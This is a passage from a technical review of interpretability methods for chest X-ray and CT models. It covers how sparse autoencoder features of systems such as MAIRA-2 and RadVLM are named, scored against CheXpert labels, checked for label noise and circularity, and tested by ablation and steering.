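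The naming model's skill also limits how accurate the names can be. Renzulli and colleagues used a compressed version of MedGemma-4B, whose answers Sadanandan and Behzadan could sometimes flip by rewording the question. If the same model also scores the names, it may repeat a misreading and confirm a wrong name.

Wesp and colleagues used the larger MedGemma 27B to name features of CT and MRI encoders. For each encoder, they chose the 100 features whose top images most consistently showed the same organs. They gave MedGemma five images per feature, along with metadata such as the scan type and anatomy. In a separate run, MedGemma was given the same five images and ranked the feature's own name against four names from other features. It ranked the feature's own name first for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features, compared with an average of 20 for random guessing.

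That test is easier than detection on new inputs. The judge saw the images that had produced the name, and the four alternatives came from random features, so it could pick a name about the abdomen just because the others were about the head. The result shows that MedGemma can describe anatomy and scan type consistently, but the scans showed no disease, so it isn't evidence that the model could tell edema from pneumonia.

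In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) selected about 5,000 patterns from a chest X-ray classifier. They haven't named the patterns yet, but plan to do so by giving Claude 4.5 Sonnet both the images and excerpts from the accompanying reports. CheXagent, a model built to answer questions about chest X-rays, could also be used to name features, though none of these studies did so.

### Naming a feature by its effect

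All the methods so far name a feature by what activates it, but some features may be easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one such feature in a general language model. It made the model produce words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6.

To name such a feature, researchers strengthen it while the model writes and describe how the text changes. Paulo and colleagues score the description by how much more probable a second language model finds it after reading the altered text:

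score = average of log p(description | altered text) − log p(description | original text)

Suppose the description is "mentions a chest tube". If the second model gives it a probability of 0.02 after the altered report and 0.005 after the original, that pair of reports contributes log 4, or about 1.4, to the score. Researchers have to compare features at the same overall strength of intervention, because a strong enough intervention can make the report-writing model repeat one phrase, and that repetition is easy to describe whatever the feature normally does.

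In a sample of features from that language model, fuzzing scores for ordinary names had a slight negative correlation with scores for names based on effects. So some of MAIRA-2's low-scoring features might have clear effects on the report. Bouzid and colleagues suggest looking for such features, but note that radiology has few of the tools needed, such as models that answer questions about chest X-rays or generate altered versions of them.

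## Checking features against labelled findings

A high detection score shows that a language model can match a name to a feature's examples, but not that a feature named "pleural effusion" is active for patients who have one. Researchers can test that by comparing the feature's activity with labelled findings, but many of the labels are wrong.

### Where the labels come from

Most chest X-ray studies use the 14 categories of CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital that Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) introduced in *CheXpert*. Twelve are abnormalities, such as pleural effusion, atelectasis and fracture, and the other two are "Support Devices" and "No Finding". The categories don't separate a left effusion from a right one or a breathing tube from a catheter, so they can't confirm a feature name that specific.

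Irvin and colleagues wrote software that takes the labels from the Impression, the summary at the end of a radiologist's report. It works in three steps:

1. Search the text for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled.
2. Use grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain.
3. Combine the mentions. One positive mention makes the category positive. Without one, any uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, a negative mention makes it negative. A category with no mention stays blank.

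The software checks for "cannot exclude" before "exclude", because "cannot exclude pneumothorax" expresses doubt and a rule for "exclude" would treat it as a denial. On 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled, the software's average F1 was 0.948 for detecting mentions of findings, 0.899 for recognizing negation and 0.770 for recognizing uncertainty.

Some of the remaining errors reverse the report's meaning. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) describe a report that the software labelled positive for fracture despite the words "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture". In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) show a film labelled positive for pneumonia although the radiologist had written that nothing suggested it.

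CheXbert, a labeler built by Smit and colleagues, is a language model trained first on the older software's labels and then on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists. Its average F1 on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports was 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the older software and 0.805 for one radiologist scored against another. CheXbert therefore labels reports about as well as a radiologist does.

Newer labelers use larger language models. GPT-4o got 98.6% of 61,488 labels right in *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), though the X-rays were of the collarbone, elbow and thumb rather than the chest. The labeler in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) covers 76 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, so it could be used to check more specific feature names.

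### When the report and the film disagree

A label can match the report and still be wrong about the image. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens in 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists labelled the images by majority vote without seeing the reports, and another radiologist labelled the Impression sections of the reports without seeing the images. The table compares the agreement between those two sets of labels with CheXbert's accuracy at reading reports. It gives ranges because uncertain report labels can be counted as either agreeing with the image labels or contradicting them.

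| Finding | Positive in CheXpert | Uncertain in CheXpert | CheXbert's F1 at reading reports | F1 between report labels and image labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 56.4% | 0.5% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Lung opacity | 49.4% | 2.3% | 0.74 | 0.68–0.69 |
| Pleural effusion | 40.3% | 5.0% | 0.92 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Pulmonary edema | 26.1% | 6.2% | 0.88 | 0.45–0.58 |
| Atelectasis | 15.6% | 15.7% | 0.94 | 0.23–0.60 |
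| Cardiomegaly | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0.82 | 0.42–0.46 |

CheXbert does best on atelectasis, yet the atelectasis labels taken from reports agree poorly with the images. Better labelling software can't fix this, because the error comes from treating the report as a record of what the image shows.

These figures also limit the score a feature can get. F1 is the same whichever set of labels is treated as the truth, so a feature that matched the five radiologists perfectly would score at most 0.71 against the report labels for effusion and 0.46 for cardiomegaly. A low score against report labels is therefore weak evidence against a feature.

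The reports and the image panel disagree in opposite directions on the two findings. For cardiomegaly, the Impression was negative or didn't mention it for 101 of the 151 patients whose films showed an enlarged heart. Jain and colleagues explain that radiologists reading a series of intensive care films often don't mention the heart unless something has changed. For effusion, the report was positive in 65 cases where the image panel saw none. Many of those reports described a "trace residual" or "decreased" effusion, which the radiologist could recognize from earlier films that the panel didn't have. The Impression also leaves out some findings that appear earlier in the report, so labelling the whole report would remove some of the disagreement.

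Rafferty and Rajan's two radiologists checked 120 MIMIC-CXR films, 20 for each of six labels, and accepted 52% and 59% of the labels. For pneumothorax they accepted only 30% and 40%. Some of this is due to disagreement between the radiologists, who split on 24 films. In 19 of those, one accepted the label while the other saw nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the finding. The audit also provides little evidence about findings the labels missed, since most of the films came from positive cases. An older review of 1,000 studies, *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), found no abnormality on the film in 194 cases where the report was labelled abnormal.

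#### Uncertain and blank labels

Researchers who need a yes-or-no label can count uncertain labels as positive, count them as negative or drop those studies. In CheXpert, consolidation is labelled uncertain almost twice as often as positive, so dropping the uncertain cases would discard most of the studies in which a radiologist reported consolidation as present or possible.

Irvin and colleagues trained image classifiers with uncertain labels counted either as positive or as negative. Counting them as positive gave a higher AUROC for atelectasis (0.858 versus 0.811) but a lower one for consolidation (0.899 versus 0.932). The validation set had only 200 studies and the error ranges overlap, but there is no reason to expect one rule to suit every finding. Scoring a feature under both rules takes little extra work and shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of rule, which would make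 it unsafe to rely on.

Researchers usually count blank labels as negative. The cardiomegaly figures show how badly this can fail.

#### Regions drawn on the film

In some datasets, radiologists have also outlined the findings. An outline is good evidence that a radiologist saw the finding on that film. It also allows a test of location called the pointing game, which counts how often the strongest point of a map falls inside the outline. *XBENCH*, by Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025), combines seven such datasets, with 36 findings and 12,601 cases. It tests explanation maps, and its best model scored 84% for pneumonia but 6% for pneumothorax.

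The same test would work for a feature with a separate strength at each image patch. The test could distinguish a feature for pneumothorax from one for the chest tube if the two are in different places. It can't be used on SAE-Rad, whose features come from one vector for the whole film. MAIRA-2's SAE was trained on only the last token of each image, so its feature strengths at other patches may be unreliable.

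### Scoring one feature

A dictionary feature in a decoder has a strength at every token, while a label applies to a whole study. To compare them, researchers have to reduce the strengths to one number per study, for example by taking the largest. Taking the largest over a whole report tends to give longer reports higher values, because the feature has more chances to be active. Using the strength at one fixed position avoids this problem.

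Suppose 10,000 studies have reliable labels and 2,500 show an effusion. A feature is active on 2,000 studies, and 1,500 of those show an effusion.

precision = 1,500 / 2,000 = 0.75

recall = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

In the balanced detection test, always answering "active" also scored 0.67. Here that strategy would score only 0.40, because three quarters of the studies have no effusion, so this feature's higher score shows that it carries information about effusions. The feature is active on 60% of the studies with an effusion and 6.7% of the others, so the same feature's precision would rise to 0.90 if half the studies had an effusion.

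Suppose 400 of the 500 false activations occur in studies that show atelectasis. Fluid around the lung tends to compress the part next to it, so the two findings often occur together, and the feature might be tracking either one. Sorting the studies by both findings helps to show which. The table does this for two invented features that both match every number given so far.

| Findings on the film | Studies | Feature A active | Feature B active |
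|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and atelectasis | 1,500 | 900 (60%) | 1,400 (93%) |
| Effusion only | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 100 (10%) |
| Atelectasis only | 1,500 | 400 (27%) | 400 (27%) |
| Neither | 6,000 | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) |

Feature A is active on the same share of effusions with or without atelectasis, so "pleural effusion" is a reasonable name, although the feature is also active on some atelectasis. Feature B is almost never active when an effusion occurs alone. Its F1 is higher for atelectasis (0.72) than for effusion (0.67), but it also misses most atelectasis that occurs alone. It may represent the two findings together, or something that both produce, such as a white area at the base of the lung.

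Feature A's 400 activations on atelectasis could also reflect label errors, if those films show small effusions that nobody recorded. A radiologist could settle this by rereading a sample of them, mixed with films on which the feature doesn't activate so that the radiologist can't guess which are which.

This kind of sorting works only for findings that someone has labelled. A feature that responds to portable X-ray machines would be active mostly on images of very sick patients, so it would correlate with half the CheXpert categories. No CheXpert label would reveal that the feature was responding to the machine.

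Some labels conflate findings that often occur together. Jain and colleagues found that the odds of a lung opacity on the film were 4.4 times as high when the report was labelled positive for effusion. They trained their labeler, VisualCheXbert, to predict an image classifier's output from the report text, which raised the average F1 against radiologists' image labels from 0.54 to 0.68. But a labeler trained this way can mark an opacity as present because the report mentions an effusion. Although such labels are useful for training a classifier, they make it harder to tell which of the two findings a feature represents.

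### Searching through thousands of features

Checking one named feature against one label is a single comparison. Searching a dictionary the size of MAIRA-2's for features that match any CheXpert category takes far more:

16,384 features × 14 labels = 229,376 comparisons

If no feature had any relationship to any label, about 11,500 of these comparisons would still fall below p = 0.05.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.0000002. This removes nearly all the accidental matches, but the remaining ones can still be weak. With 10,000 studies, a correlation of just over 0.05 would pass, which explains less than 0.3% of the variation in a feature's strength. The p-values are also too small if several studies come from the same patient, because the formula treats all studies as independent.

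Picking the best of many features inflates its score more when the finding is rare. Suppose all 16,384 features had random strengths. With 2,500 positive studies out of 10,000, the best feature would have an AUROC of about 0.53 by luck. With 20 positive studies, it would reach about 0.76, close to the 0.776 of Harrison.Rad 1.5's effusion direction. A good score for a rare finding therefore means little if it comes from the same cases used to pick the feature.

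The remedy is to choose the feature using one group of patients and score it on another. Researchers can also repeatedly shuffle the labels between patients, rerun the whole search and record the best score each time. A real match should beat nearly all of those scores.

### Three studies of models that don't write reports

Most published comparisons between SAE features and labels use models that embed or classify images. They show how to make the comparison but can't show what a report generator's features represent.

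| | MedSAE | CXR-LanIC | CT and MRI study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model examined | MedCLIP, which embeds chest X-rays | A chest X-ray classifier | BiomedParse and DINOv3, which embed image slices |
| Candidate features | 8,192 | 1.5 million, cut to about 5,000 | 8,192 per model |
| Labels | 14 CheXpert categories | Five CheXpert categories | 121 organs |
| Source of the labels | Reports | Reports | Images |
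| Comparison | Correlation with each label | Classifier built on the features | Shared organs in each feature's top ten images |

For MedSAE, Renzulli and colleagues used a balanced set with 200 images per category and calculated the correlation between each feature's strength and each label. They then measured how far each feature's correlations concentrate on a few labels:

share for a label = size of its correlation / sum of the sizes for all labels

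entropy = −(sum of share × log₂ share)

A feature that correlates with only one label has an entropy of 0, and one that correlates equally with all 14 has an entropy of 3.8. The average was 2.25 for the SAE's features, equivalent to an even spread over 4.8 labels, and 2.38 for MedCLIP's original units, equivalent to 5.2 labels. The typical feature was therefore still far from matching a single finding. The researchers had also chosen the SAE's settings to minimize this entropy on the same images, which favors the SAE in this comparison.

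Entropy ignores how strongly a feature correlates with a label, so a feature with a correlation of 0.02 for one label and zero for the rest would get a perfect score. It would be more useful to know whether the features that MedGemma named for effusions are the ones that correlate with the effusion label. Renzulli and colleagues had both the names and the correlations but analyzed them separately.

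Tang and colleagues built CXR-LanIC from 100 transcoders, small networks that resemble SAEs but predict one set of activations from another. Each transcoder has 15,000 units. The researchers kept about 5,000 of the 1.5 million units (the method section gives 500 to 1,000), partly through manual review that favored units related to the five findings. A simple classifier then predicts each finding from 20 to 50 of these units.

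The paper describes the resulting accuracy as competitive, but the only figure it gives is an average of 0.88 for the original classifier. A model that always predicted "absent" would reach 0.88 for a finding present in 12% of films. A more serious problem is that the transcoders take as input both the film and the radiologist's report, including the Impression, which is where the labels come from. A pattern could therefore predict "effusion" because the word was in its input.

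The CT and MRI study by Wesp and colleagues uses organ labels instead of report text. Its slices come from 1,844 scans, and each slice is labelled with the organs visible in it. They scored each feature by taking the ten slices that activated it most and multiplying coherence by specificity. Coherence is the average overlap between the organs in each pair of slices, and specificity is how far the ten slices concentrate on a few organs. Across 32 SAE settings, the average score of the ten best features ranged from 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3 and from 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse. For the untrained copy of BiomedParse, it ranged from 0.038 to 0.202.

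The untrained copy is the most valuable part of the design because it shows how much apparent meaning arises without learning. Only the better BiomedParse settings beat it. Wesp and colleagues also count 3,682 BiomedParse features as coherent because they beat the average coherence of random sets of ten slices. That is a low bar, since about half of random sets would also beat that average. A feature's top ten slices might also be neighbors from a single scan, and would then share organs even if the feature responded only to that patient.

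Ten features per model kept 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUROC for identifying anatomy and 82.4% of DINOv3's. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the features kept a smaller share of the performance above chance, about 73% for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3. These scores cover only anatomy because the scans excluded disease.

### When names and labels come from the same reports

CXR-LanIC has the most direct form of circularity, but the problem can arise even when a feature's activations come only from the film. Suppose a feature of SAE-Rad responds to films taken of patients lying down in intensive care. Many of these patients have effusions, so most of the reports that Claude receives contain the word "effusion", and Claude names the feature "pleural effusion". Software then extracts effusion labels from similar reports, and the labels agree with the name. This agreement confirms that reports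 on these films tend to contain the word "effusion", which is why Claude chose the name. Labels from new patients don't help, because radiologists write those reports in the same way.

With MAIRA-2, the radiologist's findings were also in the input, so the reports could supply the activations, the names and the labels.

Radiologists' labels of the images break the circle, and the studies where the image and the report disagree are the most useful. The counts that Jain and colleagues give for effusion imply this breakdown of their 500 studies:

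| Effusion on the film | Effusion in the Impression | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 93 |
| Yes | No | 11 |
| No | Yes | 65 |
| No | No | 331 |

A feature that responds to what the film shows should be active on the 11 cases and inactive on the 65, and one that responds to the habits of report writing should do the opposite. Cardiomegaly would make a better test than effusion, which has only 11 cases of one kind. For cardiomegaly, there are 101 enlarged hearts that the Impression left out and 15 that only the Impression contained.

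The five radiologists labelled the images without seeing earlier films, but MAIRA-2 can receive one. A feature that is active on a "residual" effusion may therefore be right when the panel was wrong. Giving the model only the current film would make the comparison fair.

### The film against the generated report

In a report generator, a feature could also track whether the model is about to report the finding, rather than whether the finding is on the film. Such a feature would look like a good detector of the finding, because the model is usually right. To tell the two kinds of feature apart, researchers can have the model write reports and sort the studies into four groups, by whether the finding is on the film and whether it is in the generated report. The table gives invented numbers for effusion in 10,000 studies.

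| Effusion on the film | Effusion in the generated report | Studies | Feature that follows the film | Feature that follows the coming report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,900 | Active | Active |
| Yes | No (missed) | 600 | Active | Silent |
| No | Yes (invented) | 450 | Silent | Active |
| No | No | 7,050 | Silent | Silent |

The feature that tracks what the report is about to say would have an F1 of 0.78 against the image labels, better than the feature in the earlier worked example. Only the 1,050 missed and invented effusions show that it isn't tracking the film. A feature could also be active only when an effusion is both on the film and in the report, which might mean that it represents a strong or obvious effusion.

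Unlike the experiment that swaps films and input text, this test uses unaltered inputs and relies on the errors that report generators often make. *HalluCXR* (2026) counted 22,560 invented and 13,542 omitted findings across several vision-language models. Effusions were among the most often invented, at 28.2%, and the models missed pneumothorax in 71.2% of cases.

Several details decide whether the test works:

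- **Position.** The feature has to be read before the model writes about the finding, at a position that every study has. The last prompt token is the obvious choice, but the training data for MAIRA-2's SAE left out the fixed parts of the prompt, so the SAE may be unreliable there.
- **Image labels.** Labels from the radiologist's report would put studies in the wrong rows. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) point out that radiologists leave out subtle findings and that models trained on their reports learn to do the same. An effusion that both omitted would count as absent.
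- **Severity.** Missed effusions are probably smaller than reported ones, so a feature that follows the film may be weaker on them for that reason alone. Comparing missed and reported effusions of similar size would deal with this. Invented effusions may likewise fall on films that look as if they show one.
- **Labels for the generated report.** These need the same care with negation and uncertainty. *RadMatch*, by Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to split a report into single findings, each marked normal or abnormal, and to match them with those in another report. Radiologists who checked its work on 60 studies confirmed 98.5% of the matches.

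No published study appears to have run this test on the individual features of a report generator. The closest result comes from *SelfCue* (2026), which used probes on a CT report generator. The probes detected abnormalities with an average AUROC of 0.839 to 0.848 at every layer tested in the language model, but the written reports scored 0.739. Similar gaps appeared with a different image encoder and a different language model. The paper's interpretation is that the model holds information about abnormalities that it omits from its reports.

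Part of that gap may come from how the probe and the reports were scored. A probe gives a graded score, while a report either mentions a finding or doesn't. If the reports' AUROC comes from yes-or-no mentions, it has to be lower than the AUROC of a graded score based on the same information. For scores that follow bell curves of equal width, replacing the graded score with the best possible yes-or-no decision lowers an AUROC of 0.848 to about 0.77, which would account for roughly three quarters of the gap. Listing the probe's scores separately for reported, missed, invented and absent findings would avoid this problem and amount to the four-way test for probes.

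Before concluding that a feature contains information about a missed effusion, researchers should also check that it predicts the effusion better than the rest of the generated report does. An effusion is already more likely, for example, when the report mentions an enlarged heart and edema. For general language models, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a baseline using ten simple properties of the visible answer could match or beat probes on the model's activations.

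## Which findings have been matched to features

In an appendix to their MAIRA-2 study, Bouzid and colleagues list 75 dictionary features. For each, they give GPT-4o's description, its detection score, and the number of sampled token positions, out of 500,000, on which the feature was active. They started with features that scored above 0.85, then added frequently active ones by hand because those had seemed easier to steer. The table gives a selection, with shortened descriptions.

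| Kind | Feature | Description | Score | Active positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormality | 13515 | Raised hemidiaphragm | 0.97 | 159 |
| | 14586 | Plate-like or linear atelectasis | 0.94 | 533 |
| | 11509 | Rib fractures | 0.89 | 1,123 |
| | 1336 | Aortic tortuosity (a winding aorta) or calcification | 0.89 / 0.86 | 11,796 |
| | 1374 | Presence of atelectasis | 0.88 | 3,349 |
| | 6105 | Mentions and descriptions of atelectasis | 0.88 | 3,109 |
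| | 4875 | Cardiomegaly | 0.86 | 4,444 |
| | 6412 | Pleural effusions | 0.84 | 5,922 |
| Devices and surgery | 11240 | Chest tube placement or removal | 0.96 / 0.94 | 1,365 |
| | 13592 | Surgical clips | 0.96 | 416 |
| | 8757 | Central line with a specific position | 0.92 | 420 |
| | 9995 | Pacemaker | 0.85 | 831 |
| Normal film | 10709 | Clear lungs, with common findings absent | 0.87 | 1,761 |
| Change over time | 1646 | Change in disease since earlier imaging | 0.79 | 30,532 |
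| | 1599 | Findings described without comparison | 0.79 | 98,759 |
| Wording | 12106 | Use of "however" | 0.93 / 0.88 | 660 |
| | 9473 | Use of "possible" or "possibly" | 0.86 | 677 |
| | 10643 | Telephone notification of findings | 0.86 | 999 |

Where two scores appear, the first comes from the main text and the second from the appendix. Bouzid and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Some of the best scores rest on few examples. The top-scoring feature, for a raised hemidiaphragm, was active on only 159 positions. Test examples came from half of the patients, and the active ones came from the top fifth of activations, which would leave about 16, several of which could come from the same report. Of the 56 listed features that score 0.85 or higher, at least 28 were active on fewer than 1,000 positions, probably too few to supply the intended 100 active test examples.

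The features for change over time are active much more often. Feature 1599, for example, was active on about a fifth of all positions. One film can't show change, so these features must depend on an earlier film, an earlier report or the wording of the current report. They could also respond to the prompt, which has "N/A" in place of the earlier report when there isn't one.

The telephone feature doesn't correspond to anything on the film. Radiologists report a phone call to a colleague after making one, but MAIRA-2 makes no calls, so any it reports are made up. Bouzid and colleagues give notes about contact with physicians as an example of text that steering might prevent.

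### How many features concern findings

The groups that Bouzid and colleagues use in the appendix allow a partial count:

| Kind | All listed features | Scoring 0.85 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Devices and surgery | 32 | 25 |
| Abnormal findings | 27 | 21 |
| Normal findings | 4 | 4 |
| Change over time | 4 | 1 |
| Wording and other text | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 75 | 56 |

The researchers give the total as 74, although the appendix has 75 rows. The right-hand column is the better guide because it should include most of the 61 features they count above 0.85. Fifty of the 56 descriptions concern something a radiologist could see on the film. Of the five text features, two are named after the image tags the researchers added for GPT-4o, so only three concern wording in the reports.

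Bouzid and colleagues didn't give the same count for the 288 features that scored above 0.75. They didn't sort these features by kind, and the appendix omits more than 200 of them. Anyone could sort them using the descriptions and scores publicly released with Microsoft Research's *Model Card for MAIRA-2-SAE*. The proportions might well differ, because the top scorers are the features whose activity is easiest to predict from text. That may also be why devices are so prominent. Reports describe tubes and lines in stock phrases that a language model can easily recognize, often with a distance from a landmark.

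The division between findings and wording also depends on how GPT-4o phrased a description. Feature 6108, described as "Findings of pulmonary vascular congestion or pulmonary edema", is in the abnormality group, while feature 9272, described as "Use of 'congestion' in radiology findings", is in the text group. Either feature might respond to congestion itself or to the word.

### RadVLM's twelve features

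For RadVLM, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe 12 features at layer 16, chosen mainly for their effect on report errors. They didn't give the features clinical names or detection scores, so there is no count of well-scored features. They suggested a pattern for each feature based on the three places in RadVLM's reports where it was strongest. The last column below gives the number of studies, out of 9,951, in which the feature's reading exceeded 2 at least once.

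| Feature | Suggested pattern | Text where it is strongest | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Incidental findings | Old rib fractures, a nerve stimulator | 9,951 |
| 5872 | Anatomic checklist | Clear lungs, then the heart outline | 9,951 |
| 8368 | Late repetition, devices | A repeated valve sentence, a stomach tube | 7,294 |
| 2541 | Paired findings | Effusion with atelectasis beside it | 6,798 |
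| 28456 | Anatomic detail | Opacities at both lung bases | 4,952 |
| 31611 | Support-device language | Positions of catheter and lead tips | 2,853 |
| 4240 | Chain of negations | A closing list of absent findings | 825 |
| 7046 | Precise laterality | Air under the skin on the right | 502 |
| 29962 | Generic normal template | A tortuous aorta, then absent findings | 390 |
| 16965 | Explicit negation | "There is no evidence of pneumothorax" | 290 |
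| 20872 | Anatomic checklist (bones) | Clear lungs, then the bones | 152 |
| 15810 | Repetition loop | The same valve sentence, over and over | 43 |

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues interpret all 12 features as writing habits or fixed templates, nearly the reverse of the MAIRA-2 list. Much of this difference probably comes from the methods. For MAIRA-2, GPT-4o looked for a property that separated active from inactive examples. The RadVLM researchers selected features that change the number of errors, then read a few snippets without comparing them to inactive examples.

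Some of their labels could easily be different. Feature 7046 might represent air under the skin rather than careful use of "right" and "left", and feature 2541 might represent effusions. "Incidental findings" is a poor description of feature 1925, which passed the threshold in every study. The threshold applies to the raw reading, so these counts can include positions where the SAE would have dropped the feature because 64 others were stronger. A detection test like MAIRA-2's would help choose between the labels.

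Readers can examine these 12 RadVLM features, along with 12 each from CheXOne and LLaVA-Rad, in *SAE Feature Explorer*, the project's online dashboard. The RadVLM features were picked for their effects, so we can't tell from them what share of RadVLM's 32,768 dictionary features per layer concern findings.

### Coverage of the CheXpert categories

The table below compares the descriptions of the 75 MAIRA-2 features with the 14 CheXpert categories. It leaves out feature 6987, which combines congestion, cardiomegaly and effusion.

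| CheXpert category | Matching features | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Support Devices | 26 | Breathing tubes, chest tubes, central lines, pacemakers and others |
| No Finding | 4 | Clear lungs or no acute disease |
| Atelectasis | 3 | Atelectasis in general (two features), plate-like atelectasis |
| Cardiomegaly | 2 | Enlarged heart (two features) |
| Pleural Effusion | 2 | Effusions, blunted costophrenic angles (the corners between ribs and diaphragm, where fluid collects) |
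| Fracture | 2 | Rib fractures, healed rib fractures |
| Edema | 1 | Vascular congestion or edema |
| Pleural Other | 1 | Pleural scarring or thickening |
| Pneumothorax | Partial | Change in a pneumothorax over time, checks after chest tube removal |
| Lung Opacity | Partial | Opacity or atelectasis behind the heart |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | None | |
| Lung Lesion | None | |
| Consolidation | None | |
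| Pneumonia | None | |

Eight categories have at least one clear match, two have partial matches and four have none. Consolidation appears in two descriptions of normal films, but only as an absent finding.

Bouzid and colleagues point out that the features are often more specific than the CheXpert categories, and devices are the best example. CheXpert has one label for all devices, while the dictionary has separate features for PICC lines (long catheters inserted through the arm), Swan-Ganz catheters (threaded through the heart to measure pressures) and feeding tubes. Six more features in the device group describe stents or traces of surgery, such as clips and the wires that close the breastbone. However, feature 6108 is broader than CheXpert's "Edema" because it covers both congestion and edema.

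Of the 27 abnormality features, 14 have no category of their own in CheXpert. They cover a tortuous aorta, calcification, emphysema and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, scoliosis, a raised hemidiaphragm, hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) and low lung volumes. Searching only for features that correlate with CheXpert labels could miss them.

#### What a missing feature means

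This table doesn't prove that MAIRA-2 has no representation of pneumonia. The most basic reason is that the appendix is a selection, and the public release might contain a pneumonia feature that scored 0.80.

If an SAE's dictionary has no separate feature for pneumonia, the dictionary may be too small. A small dictionary may spread pneumonia over several features or merge it with something else. Feature 14427, for example, is described as an opacity behind the heart that indicates "volume loss or infection". Microsoft Research has also released dictionaries with 8,192 and 32,768 features, and GPT-4o has named the features in the smaller one. If a pneumonia feature appeared only in the largest dictionary, size would be a likely explanation, although differences between training runs could also explain it. All of these dictionaries come from one US hospital's X-rays, so they may also lack features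 for conditions that are rare there.

The way the features were named could also be responsible. Radiologists infer pneumonia from an opacity together with the patient's symptoms, and they usually hedge the diagnosis. A pneumonia feature might therefore be active on many different phrases, which would make it hard for GPT-4o to describe briefly. A lung nodule feature that responded to the image before the text mentioned a nodule would probably also score low, because GPT-4o was given only the text.

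A linear probe could help separate these explanations from a real gap in the model. If a probe at layer 15 detected pneumonia well on held-out films, that layer would contain the information, and the dictionary or the naming would have missed it. If the probe failed, MAIRA-2 might still represent pneumonia at another layer or nonlinearly.

### Why several features have the same description

The two general atelectasis features, 1374 and 6105, have the same score and were active on similar numbers of positions. One description refers to the "presence" of atelectasis and the other to "mentions and descriptions" of it. GPT-4o had only text to work from in both cases, so the difference in wording may not be evidence that one feature responds to the film and the other to the text.

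Bouzid and colleagues say in their paper that repeated descriptions "may be evidence" of splitting or composition, but their poster presents these as the cause. Splitting might give atelectasis one feature for each side of the chest. Composition, the merging of things that often occur together, might produce features for "new atelectasis" and "unchanged atelectasis". Either could lead to identical descriptions because the researchers asked GPT-4o for the shortest possible explanation, which would be "atelectasis" each time.

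Two features are less likely to encode the same information, because MAIRA-2's SAE can use only 256 features per token on average and a duplicate would waste one.

Three features have essentially the same description, a raised hemidiaphragm, but two of them differ greatly in how often they are active. Feature 13515 was active on 159 positions and feature 7458 on 14,739, about 93 times as many. Feature 7458 may cover the finding in general while 13515 covers a narrow version of it. Feature 7458 may also respond to other things. Its score of 0.82 reflects only the strongest fifth of its activations, so nearly 11,800 positions remain untested.

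RadVLM has a similar pair. Features 5872 and 20872 are both "anatomic checklist" features, but 5872 appears in every study, usually in the second half of the report, while 20872 appears in 152 studies, usually near the beginning. According to the dashboard, no two of the 12 directions have a cosine similarity above 0.11, so these two are not copies. Computing the cosine similarity of the two atelectasis features in MAIRA-2's released dictionary would take seconds.

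*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the 2025 paper that introduced the nested SAE design used for MAIRA-2, reports less absorption and composition than in other SAEs, but slightly worse reconstruction. Those comparisons used an average of 40 active features per token. MAIRA-2's SAE uses 256 active features and reverses the group sizes, so the benefit may not have carried over.

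### Whether the features respond to the film

Because the radiologist's text was in the input, none of the scores shows that a MAIRA-2 feature responds to the image. Feature 13506, "Mention of scoliosis in radiological comparisons", could have reached its score of 0.90 by responding only to the word "scoliosis". Responding only to text would fit the name of the "however" feature, but it would make the effusion feature's name misleading.

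The model card and the paper also differ on how much image data the dictionary was trained on. The model card lists image tokens as excluded, but according to the paper, the last token of each image was kept. The two features named after image tags suggest that the paper is right, since they would otherwise have had no image tokens to respond to.

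## Changing a feature and reading the new report

A feature can match its name and the labelled findings without affecting the report. To test whether the model uses the feature, researchers change it, keep the film and prompt the same, and compare the new report with the original. Ablation removes the feature, while steering adds or subtracts a chosen amount of its direction.

### What ablation and steering test

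For a dictionary feature with direction d and strength s at some position, the two edits are:

ablation: new activation = old activation − s × d

steering: new activation = old activation + α × d

The researcher picks α, which is positive to promote the concept and negative to suppress it. The later layers then run on the edited activation.

Ablation removes whatever a feature contributes at each token, while negative steering subtracts the same amount at every token. Suppose an effusion feature has a strength of 6 at one token and 0 at the next. Ablation subtracts 6d at the first token and nothing at the second. Steering with α = −10 subtracts 10d at both, which leaves the equivalent of strengths of −4 and −10. SAE strengths are never negative, so negative steering may push the model into states that no real film produces.

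If ablating a feature removes a sentence about an effusion from the report, the model was relying on that feature to write it. If the sentence stays, the model may not use the feature, or a duplicate feature may have made up for the loss. Duplicates are less of a problem for steering, which adds the feature instead, but steering is weaker evidence that the model normally uses it. If steering makes an effusion appear in the report, the later layers can turn the feature into words, but they may not do so on ordinary films. The evidence would be strongest if ablating the feature removed the finding and adding the feature introduced it.

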